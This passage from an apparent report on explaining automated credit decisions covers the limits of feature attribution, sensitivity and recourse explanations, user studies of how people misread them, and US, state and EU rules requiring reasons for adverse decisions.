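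The theorem concerns a user who sees the attributions and has to choose between two descriptions of how the model responds to a small change in one feature, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". We can judge the user's method by its accuracy on models whose output rises and its accuracy on models whose output falls. Tossing a coin gives 50% on both, while always answering "rises" gives 100% and 0%. The two rates add up to 100% for any method that ignores the attributions, and by the theorem, no method based on the attributions can guarantee a higher total.

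Two conditions must hold. First, part of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes the user cares about. A single training example outside that range is enough. Second, the class of possible models must include ones that combine the behavior in question near the person's value with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

The proof relies on changing the model outside the range of values the user cares about. Suppose a feature is 1 for this person and 0 at the baseline, and the user cares about values from 0.9 to 1.1. Take a model that equals z − 1 in that range, so it rises there and outputs zero at 1. Its attribution is f(1) − f(0), which is −f(0). Between 0 and 0.9 the model can follow any straight line, so f(0) can be any number, and so can the attribution. For example, if f(0) is 5, the attribution is −5. The same construction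 works for the falling model 1 − z, so for every possible attribution there is a model that rises in that range and a model that falls in it that both receive that attribution. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because a model may use only one of them.

Considering only a narrower range of changes doesn't help, because the attribution still depends on the output at the baseline. The gradient at the person's own input doesn't depend on the baseline, so it avoids this problem for small enough changes.

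The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees. A user who knows only that the model is a neural network can't rule out the models in the proof, but training might rarely produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study an average case, with models of the form azⁿ − z, where a is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model at the start of this section is one of them, with a = 0.75 and n = 2. They show that the attribution at z = 1 can have the opposite sign from the slope in more than a quarter of these models. For example, suppose n is 2 and the baseline is a distribution in which z averages 0 and z² averages 0.75. The attribution is then 0.25a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time.

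They also ran experiments with trained networks on eight data sets. Five were tables of data on the origin of wines, credit approvals, chess outcomes, proteins in bacteria and the age of abalone, and three were standard image collections. For each data set, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting point, and examined 20 examples per network. To measure a feature's actual effect, they moved it by small amounts in both directions and ran the network on the results, as in their gradient test described earlier. They then checked whether attributions could predict two things: whether raising the feature gave a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

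SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all of these tests. For Integrated Gradients, a baseline with every feature at its minimum generally did better than one with every feature at zero, but the researchers saw no way to know this in advance. SmoothGrad and LIME, which use only the model's behavior near the example, had mixed results like the gradient's. They did much better than guessing on some of the tables but not on images.

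These results are good evidence against reading SHAP values as predictions about small changes. The evidence is weaker for images, because each feature was a single pixel and people usually read image attributions by region. The ten networks for each data set also used the same 20 examples, so the experiments cover few distinct cases.

People have made the inference that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Ruishan Liu and others used Shapley values to judge how the rules on who may join a cancer trial affect its results. Liu's team took values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect. But a Shapley value is an average, so it can also be close to zero when a rule helps in some combinations of rules and hurts in others. Running the model with and without the rule would show whether it has an effect, and for continuous features, random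 queries have the guarantee described earlier.

### Advice that has to jump

A lender might instead try to design an attribution method that works as advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that such a method must sometimes give nearly identical people very different attributions.

Fokkema and colleagues set a low standard for advice, which they call recourse sensitivity. An attribution has one number per feature, so we can read it as a direction in which to move the input. If a person can get a satisfactory output by moving their input a distance of at most δ, the attribution must point toward at least one input that achieves this. It doesn't have to show how far to move, and if the person has no recourse, the attribution can be anything. They also want the method to be robust, which means that a tiny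 change in the input never causes an abrupt change in the attribution.

The function x² shows the conflict. Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by up to 2. Moving right by 2 adds 4x + 4, which is enough if x is at least −0.75. Moving left by 2 adds 4 − 4x, which is enough if x is at most 0.75. For its sign to show a direction that works, the attribution must be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. If it changes continuously with x, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it shows no direction even though the person has recourse in both.

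This can happen with any model for which some people must raise a feature and others must lower it, with an overlap in the middle. The credit model mentioned earlier may well create such an overlap, because it approved, refused and then again approved the same person as their use of available credit fell.

Fokkema and colleagues give an example based on one author's failed attempts to get a Dutch railway card. A website accepts a profile picture if the squared difference in average brightness between the person and the background is large enough. If the two are equally bright, making either one darker would help, but the gradient is zero at every pixel. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all produced flat maps that didn't show how to change the picture.

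Existing methods either fail to provide recourse at some inputs or change their answer abruptly between similar inputs. SmoothGrad's output varies continuously, but for x² it returns 2x, which is zero at x = 0 and so gives a person there no direction to move. A search for the nearest counterfactual always finds recourse if any exists, but its advice can change abruptly. If a model refuses everyone inside a circle, the nearest way out is straight outward, so two people close together on opposite sides of the center receive opposite advice.

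Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness before recourse, which seems right, because a person can use advice that differs from a neighbor's but can't use advice that fails. They also suggest several ways around the conflict:

- A lender can use a model for which the nearest approved input is always unique. This is true if the approved region is convex, meaning that every input on a straight line between two approved inputs is also approved. Linear models satisfy this condition.
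- An explanation can return the whole set of directions that work, such as "darken the background or darken the person", instead of choosing one.
- An explanation can use more abstract features. "Increase the contrast" is the same advice for every rejected picture, whichever part is brighter now.

The loan model fails the convexity condition if its features can take any value between 0 and 1. The inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, ⅔) both score exactly 50, but the point halfway between them scores about 47, so the bank refuses it. A single interaction can cause this, so requiring convex approved regions would exclude most of the models lenders might want to use. Returning a set of options is more practical, and some recourse methods already do it for other reasons.

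### What an explanation rules out

Both theorems concern particular uses of an explanation. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask more generally whether an explanation reveals anything about what the model does with other inputs.

Their definition starts from what the recipient already knows, such as that the model is a decision tree. Many trees would give this applicant the same score, and the explanation rules out those that would have produced a different explanation. The possible models could also give many combinations of outputs on a random sample of other inputs. An explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample, it has some chance of ruling out at least one of these combinations. That is an easy standard to meet, but common explanations often fail it.

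If the recipient knows that a model is exactly linear, the score and gradient at one point determine the whole model. Adding a tiny ripple, such as 0.001 × sin(100,000z), changes any output by at most 0.001 but can change the slope by up to 100. If the recipient can't rule out such ripples, they can't infer anything about outputs elsewhere from the slope at one point.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
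|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even with a limit on its slopes | a function with limits on its slopes and on how fast they change |
| SHAP, marginal filling-in | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree with limited depth |
| Some counterfactual | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a decision tree with limited depth |
| The nearest counterfactual | (none of these) | any of these |

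SHAP fails for deep trees because the Shapley values at an input depend only on the model's average output and its outputs on inputs that share at least one feature value with that input. If the features are continuous, a randomly chosen person almost never has exactly the same income, age or debt as the applicant. A deep enough tree can therefore give a sample of such people any outputs without affecting the applicant's Shapley values.

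A counterfactual shows the model's decision for one more input, but a complicated model may give a different decision for an input very close to it. If the counterfactual is certain to be the nearest one, it also shows that every input closer to the original receives the original decision, but most search methods can't guarantee this. Reporting the counterfactual's score also helps if the recipient knows a limit on how fast the score can change, because nearby inputs must then receive the same decision as the counterfactual.

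Collecting explanations for more people doesn't change the negative results, as long as the number of explanations is finite, because a sufficiently complicated model can fit each one on an arbitrarily small part of the input space and do anything elsewhere.

Günther and colleagues consider only what a recipient can rule out with certainty. A trained model is unlikely to contain ripples with a slope of 100, so a gradient may still support a reasonable guess about nearby inputs. They leave such probabilistic conclusions to future work. They consider explanations useful for exploring data or finding bugs, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm, but object to legal and safety-critical uses, where the recipient needs to rely on the explanation.

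A method that meets the standard may also still not be useful. SHAP is informative for models that are constant on each cell of a fixed grid, and the loan model's eight inputs form such a grid. The shares of 30, 20 and 20 rule out many formulas, but not the three in the table above, which differ on whether a high income is enough.

### Explaining the score and explaining the decision

Many methods explain a model's score, although the person is asking about the decision. The refused applicant's payment record, income and savings account for 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7 of her missing points, but for 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 of the refusal. Here the factors rank in the same order for the score and the decision, but in other cases the rankings can differ.

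Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, give an example with three yes-or-no features:

Score = A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

The system acts if the score is at least 1. Someone with all three features at 1 scores 22, and the Shapley values relative to a baseline of zeros are 6, 6 and 10. The third feature has the largest share, but it can never affect the decision, because it adds points only if A₁ or A₂ is 1, and either of those is enough to reach the threshold.

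Dividing the decision instead of the score fixes this, and the shares become ½, ½ and 0. But a system that uses the score A₁A₂ has the same shares. The first system's decision changes only if both A₁ and A₂ change, while changing either one is enough in the second. In the loan example, the applicant likewise can't tell from the shares of ⅙ for income and ⅙ for savings that they need to change both.

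A decision can depend on more than whether one prediction passes a threshold. A company might choose customers for a promotion by multiplying the predicted probability that they buy by the predicted amount they would spend. A lender might accept a risky borrower who pays a high interest rate. In these cases, an attribution for one prediction explains only one part of the calculation.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues instead recommend listing counterfactual explanations that contain no unnecessary changes. For the refused applicant, this list has the same two entries as before: her payment record, or her income together with her savings. Their method needs a replacement value for each feature, just as attribution needs a baseline. They suggest that average values may suit a manager who wants to know why the system rejected an application, while values from similar people whose applications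 succeeded may be better for an applicant who wants advice.

Such a list is a better explanation of a decision than a set of weights, but it can mislead someone asking about attribution. The shortest entry on the applicant's list is the payment record, so a reader could conclude that her income and savings hardly mattered, although they account for 40 of the 70 missing points.

### Models for which the answers agree

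In a linear model, you can calculate the score's sensitivity to a feature from that feature's attribution. If a feature has weight w, value x and baseline value b, its attribution is w(x − b), and changing the feature by some amount changes the score by w times that amount. Anyone who knows x and b can divide the attribution by x − b to get w.

The sign of an attribution doesn't show which way to change a feature. Suppose a lender's score adds 2 points for every $1,000 of income and subtracts 5 for every late payment. An applicant earns $10,000 less than average and has three more late payments than average, so the attributions are −20 and −15. Both are negative, but the applicant would improve the score by raising income and reducing late payments. In a linear model, a negative attribution shows how many points a person would gain by moving the feature to its baseline value, here the average.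 To know which direction that is, they also need to know whether they are above or below the baseline.

An additive model is a sum of separate, possibly curved functions, one per feature. Attributions and sensitivity agree here too, but only for some changes. With a single baseline, a feature's attribution is exactly how much the output changes when the feature moves from its baseline value to its actual value, whatever the other features are. The model at the start of this section has only one feature, so it is additive, and setting z to 0 does raise the output by 0.25. The mistake was applying the attribution to a small change. To predict the effect of other changes in an additive model, one can compare the feature's Shapley values for people with different values of that feature. If age contributes −0.2 for one patient and 0.1 for another, changing the first patient's age to the second's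 raises the output by 0.3.

For recourse, the applicant also needs the threshold and a list of the changes she can make. If the bank used the additive formula 20 + 30C + 20H + 20S, the shares of 30, 20 and 20 would be the exact gains from fixing each problem. She is 30 points short, so she could work out that she needs either a clean record or both other fixes. The same reasoning would give the right answer under the bank's real formula, but only by luck. It would fail under the third formula in the table, where a high income is enough.

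Even when the score is additive, the decision is not, because whether a gain of 20 points changes the decision depends on the other features. So the agreement holds for scores, and a lender that wants to use it for decisions has to publish its threshold.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Several researchers have tried to connect attribution and counterfactuals by measuring how necessary and how sufficient each feature is for the output. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures both by searching for counterfactuals. To measure necessity, it allows only one feature to change and counts how often this alters the output. To measure sufficiency, it fixes that feature and lets all the others change. If the search finds few or no counterfactuals, the fixed feature is largely sufficient for the output.

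The loan model has only eight possible inputs, so we can check them all. The last column below shows how often the bank refuses when we fix the listed features at the refused applicant's values and let the others take every possible combination. With no features fixed, the bank refuses three of the eight inputs, or 37.5%.

| Features | Does changing all of them flip the refusal? | Refusals with these features fixed |
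|---|---|---|
| C | yes | 75% |
| H | no | 50% |
| S | no | 50% |
| C and H | yes | 100% |
| C and S | yes | 100% |
| H and S | yes | 50% |

The middle column shows the effect of a change, like a responsiveness score if the person can make that change. The last column is closer to attribution, because it measures how strongly a fact supports the result. The row for income and savings shows how much the two measures can differ, since changing both facts would reverse the refusal, but keeping both low doesn't guarantee a refusal.

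Like responsiveness scores, measures of single features miss the second route to approval. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) therefore measures sets of features, which lets it detect interactions.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) finds that sufficient explanations and necessary explanations are each often incomplete, and proposes a measure that combines them with an adjustable balance. In its experiments, changing the balance revealed important features that either measure alone would have missed, and many common explanation methods failed to reliably identify sufficient or necessary features.

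These accounts describe both kinds of explanation in the same terms, but one answer still can't substitute for the other. Someone has to choose between the columns or set the balance, and this amounts to choosing the question. The accounts also don't show which changes a person can make. For example, the one feature the refused applicant can't change is her payment record, which has the highest necessity of any single feature.

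### What people infer from explanations

Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) argue in *What do algorithms explain?* that explanation algorithms can answer only a narrow kind of question, namely how to represent a model as a simple function of features that people understand. Their example is an email user who has seven reasonable questions about a spam filter, including what distinguishes spam from other email. If people bring such questions to an explanation that can't answer them, it matters whether they notice that it can't.

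Xuan and colleagues found that they usually don't. The researchers interviewed nine people without training in machine learning, using the case of Alex, the applicant for a higher credit limit. Each person saw a SHAP chart, a counterfactual explanation and a set of individual curves, one at a time, and answered the four questions about impact, direction and possible changes. People were generally right when the explanation contained the answer. When it didn't, they rarely concluded that the information was missing. Instead, they made up a plausible rule for getting it:

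- Four of the nine used the sign and size of a SHAP value to predict what would happen if the feature changed, and three used the signs as advice. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so their values were low and Alex should increase them.
- Seven took the features in the smallest counterfactual change to be the most important ones for the current score. Four inferred how a feature had affected the score from the direction in which the counterfactual changed it.
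- All nine ranked the features by the shape or steepness of the curves.

The researchers then showed participants all three explanations at once. Together these contained every answer, but most people kept relying on the one they found most intuitive. One person ranked the features from the curves, saw that the SHAP chart seemed to match, and took this as proof that curves show importance. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably correct these misunderstandings either. One person kept treating the features in a counterfactual as the important ones even after reading about SHAP.

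Nine interviews can show how people reason, but they are too few to measure how common each mistake is. Xuan and colleagues followed them with an online experiment in which 316 people saw either SHAP charts or individual curves. A third of each group received only the explanation and a short note on its meaning. Another third could ask questions of a chatbot, which told them when and why a question went beyond the explanation. For the last third, the chatbot also supplied an explanation that did answer the question. Everyone then took a ten-question test about two new applicants, without the chatbot. The right answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

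| Support | Correct answers, SHAP | Correct answers, curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and short note | 49.3% | 40.1% |
| Chatbot that points out limits | 61.5% | 49.2% |
| Chatbot that also gives the missing explanation | 76.0% | 72.0% |

The SHAP group without a chatbot got 67.6% of the answerable questions right. Their overall result implies that they recognized only about 37% of the unanswerable ones. With the full chatbot, these figures rose to 80.4% and about 73%.

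People also did better on the answerable questions, which wouldn't have happened if the chatbots had simply taught them to answer "cannot tell" more often. Some of the gain may come from extra time with the explanations, since the groups with a chatbot took more than five minutes longer. Time can't explain the difference between the two chatbots, because their groups took about equally long. The experiment didn't include counterfactual explanations, so the evidence that people misread them as statements of importance comes from the interviews.

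Explanations did little to reveal discrimination in the experiment by Skirzynski and colleagues, perhaps partly because people have difficulty with charts of contributions and may mistake them for the results of paired tests.

### Explanation cards

People draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever provides the explanation check those conclusions in advance and report which ones hold. An explanation card contains an ordinary explanation and tested statements about how far the reader can rely on it.

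One example is a 32-year-old loan applicant who has $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her and suggests increasing the balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. She is assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that being two years older won't matter. Neither assumption is certain to hold with a complicated model.

Their example of a card comes from a decision tree trained on German credit data. The card advises an applicant to open a savings account with at least 100 marks. It adds that this advice remains valid as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, that housing and other loans make no difference, and that changing jobs or having a different number of dependents might alter the decision. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual becomes informative, in the sense of their other paper, once the card states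 a region around the counterfactual in which the decision stays the same.

A complete card for the refused applicant in the loan example could be three sentences long. A clean payment record would get her the loan whatever her income and savings. High income and high savings together would also get her the loan, whatever her record. With her current record, neither high income nor high savings would be enough alone.

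The SHAP card is for a doctor who sees that age contributes −0.22 to the predicted heart disease risk of a 43-year-old patient and about zero to that of a 53-year-old. The doctor might infer that the first patient's predicted risk would be higher if the patient were older. To help check this, the card shows a band around the SHAP values, drawn from the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when age is varied in the input for each of the 50 most similar patients. The doctor can read the SHAP values as effects of age only if the band is narrow, which means the model is close to additive in this region. For one patient in the study's data, the SHAP values of similar people rose with age, but increasing the patient's own age in the input lowered the prediction.

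The SHAP card corrects a misreading of attribution by running a sensitivity test and showing the result. A doctor who only wants to know the effect of age may not need SHAP values, because the curve for that one patient shows it directly. The card makes more sense for someone who needs both attribution and sensitivity, or who already has a SHAP chart and is likely to misread it.

A card also depends on its provider, because the bank has to test its own model and report the results honestly, even when the region of validity is too small to be useful. Each combination of explanation method and audience needs its own card design.

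Nobody has tested whether explanation cards reduce misreadings, and Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work. They cite a 2024 experiment by Peter VanNostrand and others in which people more easily understood counterfactuals that covered a range of values. The chatbot experiment suggests that a card should do more than list limits, since pointing out limits raised the SHAP group's results by 12 percentage points and adding the missing explanation raised them by another 14.5. But those participants had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants before the test, while someone who receives a card with a refusal letter may read it once or not at all.

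## Which question the laws on automated decisions ask

Several laws give people a right to some explanation of an automated decision, but none separates the three questions. American credit law mostly requires attribution, the main European court ruling points toward sensitivity, and few laws require recourse.

### Principal reasons and key factors

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 federal law against discrimination in lending, entitles people to the reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, requires the statement of reasons to "be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

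The reasons a lender must give under Regulation B answer an attribution question about its decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the regulation, says in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender has to include every principal reason, even one with no obvious link to creditworthiness, such as the age of a car. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help.

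For lenders that use SHAP, the rule about factors actually scored is a legal reason to choose marginal over conditional filling-in.

The commentary allows a lender to choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, or with the average among all applicants. It also allows any other method that gives similar results. The two comparisons are attributions with different baselines. Both assume that each factor earns its own points, so neither specifies how to treat the 20 points that income and savings add only in combination.

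We can split those points equally, as Shapley values do, and try both methods on the refused applicant. Suppose a fifth of all applicants have a clean record, half have a high income and half have high savings, all independently. She falls below the average by these amounts:

| Comparison group | Payment record | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who scored exactly 50 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| All applicants | 6 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

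The first method gives her payment record as the only reason, while the second ranks it last. A bank whose model has three features can list them all, but if a model has forty features and the letter has room for four, the choice of method can determine which reasons the applicant sees.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) separately requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and up to four "key factors" that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. The lender must list the factors "in the order of their importance", measured by their effect on the score. This is also attribution, but of the score, which often comes from another company, rather than of the lender's decision. The key factors can therefore differ from the reasons for the decision, and the CFPB's commentary warns that disclosing the key factors doesn't satisfy the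 ECOA.

Duties under the FCRA also depend on where the information came from. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of rental history, where a refused borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained the record.

### The withdrawn guidance on complex models

Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), lenders could not use a complex model if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular, the CFPB added that lenders could not pick reasons from its sample checklist if those reasons didn't accurately describe the case. It withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its online list *Withdrawn Guidance*.

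The withdrawal removed the bureau's interpretation but left the act, Regulation B and the commentary on reasons in place. None of these makes an exception for complex models, so a lender that can't name the factors its model scored still breaks the rule. The bureau may now be less likely to take action against that lender.

Other parts of the regulation have changed. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) describes a lawsuit that two groups filed in October 2026 over the bureau's decision to eliminate or narrow three protections in Regulation B. The bureau's November 2025 proposal covered indirect discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programs, but not the duty to give reasons. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports a similar complaint about another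 bank regulator. Critics say its AI guidance ignores the risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons.

### State laws

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required companies to give people the principal reasons for an adverse decision, but it never took effect. The state first delayed its start from February to June 30, 2026, according to *Colorado's AI Landscape*, a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The governor then signed a replacement on May 14 (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026), and the new law's duties begin on January 1, 2027.

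The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers decisions about credit, jobs, housing, insurance, education, health care and public benefits. If an automated system materially influenced an adverse decision, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and "the role the covered ADMT [automated decision-making technology] played" in it. The question here is how much of the decision was due to the software and how much to people, which isn't quite any of the three questions in this report. A company could probably answer it without naming any features.

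The phrase "principal factors" appears in the law only in the definition of human review, which requires the reviewer to have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the system's output. The law gives the applicant no right to see these factors. She can ask how to correct wrong data, but not the score itself, and she can ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

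A lender's federal notice can also serve as the Colorado notice if it meets the state's requirements, so a refused borrower there would get the principal reasons under the ECOA and a statement about the system's role. A rejected job applicant, whom the ECOA doesn't cover, might learn only what role the system played.

Colorado's Department of Law has adopted detailed rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection and specify when a company may decline a human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the attorney general's office has said it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that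 this promise isn't binding and asked for at least twelve months to comply.

California's regulations on automated decisions take effect on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two states' rules. California's rules apply only to larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data, and only if the system substantially replaces human judgment. On request, a business must tell people how the system processed their information to produce its output, what the output was and how the business used it. Either attribution or sensitivity could meet this requirement. Businesses must generally let people opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Much of a bank's loan file may fall outside these rules, because California's privacy law exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law.

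Minnesota comes closest to requiring recourse. Its privacy act, in force since July 31, 2025, gives people the right to know why automated profiling led to a significant decision about them. If feasible, the company must also tell them "what actions the consumer might have taken to secure a different decision" and what they could do to get a different one in future. Someone whose data was wrong can have it corrected and the decision reevaluated. The provision therefore covers attribution, recourse and sensitivity, but the act exempts banks, so it wouldn't help the applicant in the loan example.

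### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Under Article 22, a person subject to such a decision can generally ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

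Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this phrase required an explanation of an individual decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of the dispute in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment found her credit standing too weak. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

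The court also suggested that a company might meet the standard by telling the person how far "a variation in the personal data taken into account" would have led to a different result. This answers a sensitivity question about a change in the input. The court did not require this form of explanation, so another clear account of how the company used the data might also meet the standard.

The suggestion does not specify which variations to report. If a bank varied income and savings only one at a time, the refused applicant would not learn that changing both would have been enough. The ruling also does not make the answer advice, since it concerns only the data the company used.

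Dun & Bradstreet had objected that the information was a trade secret. The court held that a company can't refuse disclosure on that ground alone. The company must give the disputed information to the authority or court in charge, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

### The AI Act

Two articles of the EU's AI Act deal with explanations. Article 13 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Deployers are organizations that use the system, such as banks. The article doesn't favor any of the three questions, and official technical standards, still in preparation, will probably settle what counts as transparent enough in practice. For a bank that wants to know when a score is unreliable, sensitivity tests would be more useful than a list of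 contributions.

Article 86 lets a person affected by a significant adverse decision obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. It applies when a deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system, such as one used for credit scoring. Colorado's law also covers the system's role, and "main elements" sounds like attribution. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one. The GDPR's rules cover only fully automated decisions, so Article 86 matters most when a human took part in the decision.

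Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. As Günther and colleagues set out, Article 13 now applies from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028, to systems built into regulated products. The start date of Article 86 is less clear. It is in a different part of the act, which had a general start date of August 2, 2026, so an applicant could argue that she already has the right to an explanation. A lender could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply. Even if the applicant is correct, the lender may have little information to base an explanation on until its supplier has to provide it.

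If the refused applicant were dealing with a company bound by each of these rules, she might receive the following answers:

| Duty | Closest question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA, principal reasons | attribution (decision) | Payment record, income, savings. |
| FCRA, key factors | attribution (credit score) | Your credit score was 580, mainly because of late payments and high card balances. |
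| Colorado, role of the system | none of the three | Our software gave you 20 points, and we refuse anyone below 50. |
| Minnesota, reasons and actions | attribution and recourse | Your payment record was the main reason. You could be approved by raising both your income and your savings. |
| GDPR, logic involved | sensitivity | With a clean record you would have been approved. With a high income alone you would not. |
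| AI Act, main elements | attribution (decision) | An automated score decided the case, mainly because of your payment record. |

### Why a list of reasons may not help

When Congress added the duty to give reasons, supporters expected it to educate people. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, quote a 1976 legislative document according to which rejected applicants would learn "where and how their credit status is deficient". They argue that lists of reasons and counterfactual explanations are both useful as advice only under assumptions that often don't hold.

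One assumption is that changing a feature corresponds to a clear action. Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income in thousands to 5 points for each year in their current job, and requires a score of 60. Someone who earns $45,000 and has been in the job for two years scores 55. The denial letter gives "income" as the reason, so the applicant takes a new job at $52,000. This resets the years to zero, and the score falls to 52. Another year in the old job without a raise would have brought it to 60. The letter was accurate, but it didn't mention that the score also depended on time in the current job.

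Ranking reasons also requires a common scale, which usually comes from the data. A year of employment might count as much as $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's. If an applicant's income is $8,000 below average and their length of employment is one year below average, the first lender would treat income as the larger shortfall (1.6 units against 1), and the second would choose length of employment (1 against 0.8). Neither scale reflects how hard it would be for this person to earn more.

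Advice can also conflict with the rest of a person's life. Staying in a job may improve a credit application, but it's the wrong choice for someone who needs a new employer's health insurance. The lender can't take this into account without knowing about the person's health. Barocas and colleagues see this as a paradox, because a lender would have to intrude on someone's privacy to give advice that respects their choices.

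The remaining assumptions concern the model. As earlier examples showed, it may change before an applicant reapplies, and having more of something it favors doesn't always help. If a model favors people with two to four years in a job over people with five, "length of employment" doesn't show whether the applicant's was too short or too long. Loans also differ in their interest rates, and the changes that would get someone a loan at a high rate may not be the ones that would get them a low rate.

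Wachter and colleagues proposed that the law treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended change gets the loan even if the model has changed. None of the duties above requires this.

### Explanations chosen by an interested party

A lender has to choose what to disclose, and it can choose in its own interest. As we saw, a well-chosen baseline can hide a feature's role. If the bank in the loan example sells savings accounts, it could use such a baseline to attribute its decision only to the applicant's income and savings. The letter would then advertise the bank's accounts, even though every number in it was correct. Barocas and colleagues give a similar example, in which a lender bases its advice on the interest rate that earns it the most profit.

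Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that this problem undermines post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces for an existing model, whenever the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. Different methods and settings can give different explanations of the same decision, so the provider can pick the one that suits it, and the recipient can't prove that the provider chose badly. An outside examiner who can run the model could check the choice, but could also test the model directly and so wouldn't need the explanation.

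A dishonest lender can also manipulate the model itself. In 2020, Dylan Slack and others showed how to deceive LIME and SHAP. The altered copies that these methods use often look unlike real applications, so the lender can add a filter that recognizes them. The filter sends real applications to a model that decides by race and the copies to a harmless one, so the explanation mostly describes the harmless model. A year later, Slack and others showed that counterfactual searches can be deceived too. With their models, recourse seemed equally difficult for two groups, but a slight change to the starting input revealed much easier recourse for one of them.

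The ECOA forbids the trick with the filter, because the notice would leave out a factor that the lender used, but it doesn't forbid choosing the more convenient of two honest methods. Barocas and colleagues propose requiring lenders to disclose how they generate their explanations, and suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like a lawyer's duty to a client. Disclosing the method would at least reveal the baseline, and regulators could require lenders to use the same baseline for every applicant.

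Sensitivity statements give a lender less discretion, because an auditor can check the model's output for a specified input by running the model once. The lender can still choose which changes to report. Letting applicants test any change they like would solve this problem, but someone could reconstruct the model with enough tries, so lenders are unlikely to offer it voluntarily.

### Contesting a decision

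In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court tied the right to an explanation to the right to contest the decision. In 2026, Timo Freiesleben and colleagues argued that post-hoc explanations are not enough for contesting a decision. The loan example supports their conclusion, at least for some kinds of dispute.

If the bank has confused the applicant's payments with someone else's, the reason "payment record" is all she needs to find the error. But if she did miss payments five years ago and thinks the bank shouldn't still count them, she needs to know whether payments missed that long ago predict default, how often the model is wrong about people like her, and whether the bank makes exceptions for others. Attribution, sensitivity and recourse all describe what the model does, and those descriptions can be correct even if the model predicts default very poorly.

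A human review can go further if the reviewer looks at evidence the model never received. Colorado requires reviewers to consider the available relevant primary evidence and not to default to the system's output. The applicant will have less information than the reviewer, because only the reviewer has a right to the principal factors.

### The case for the present duties

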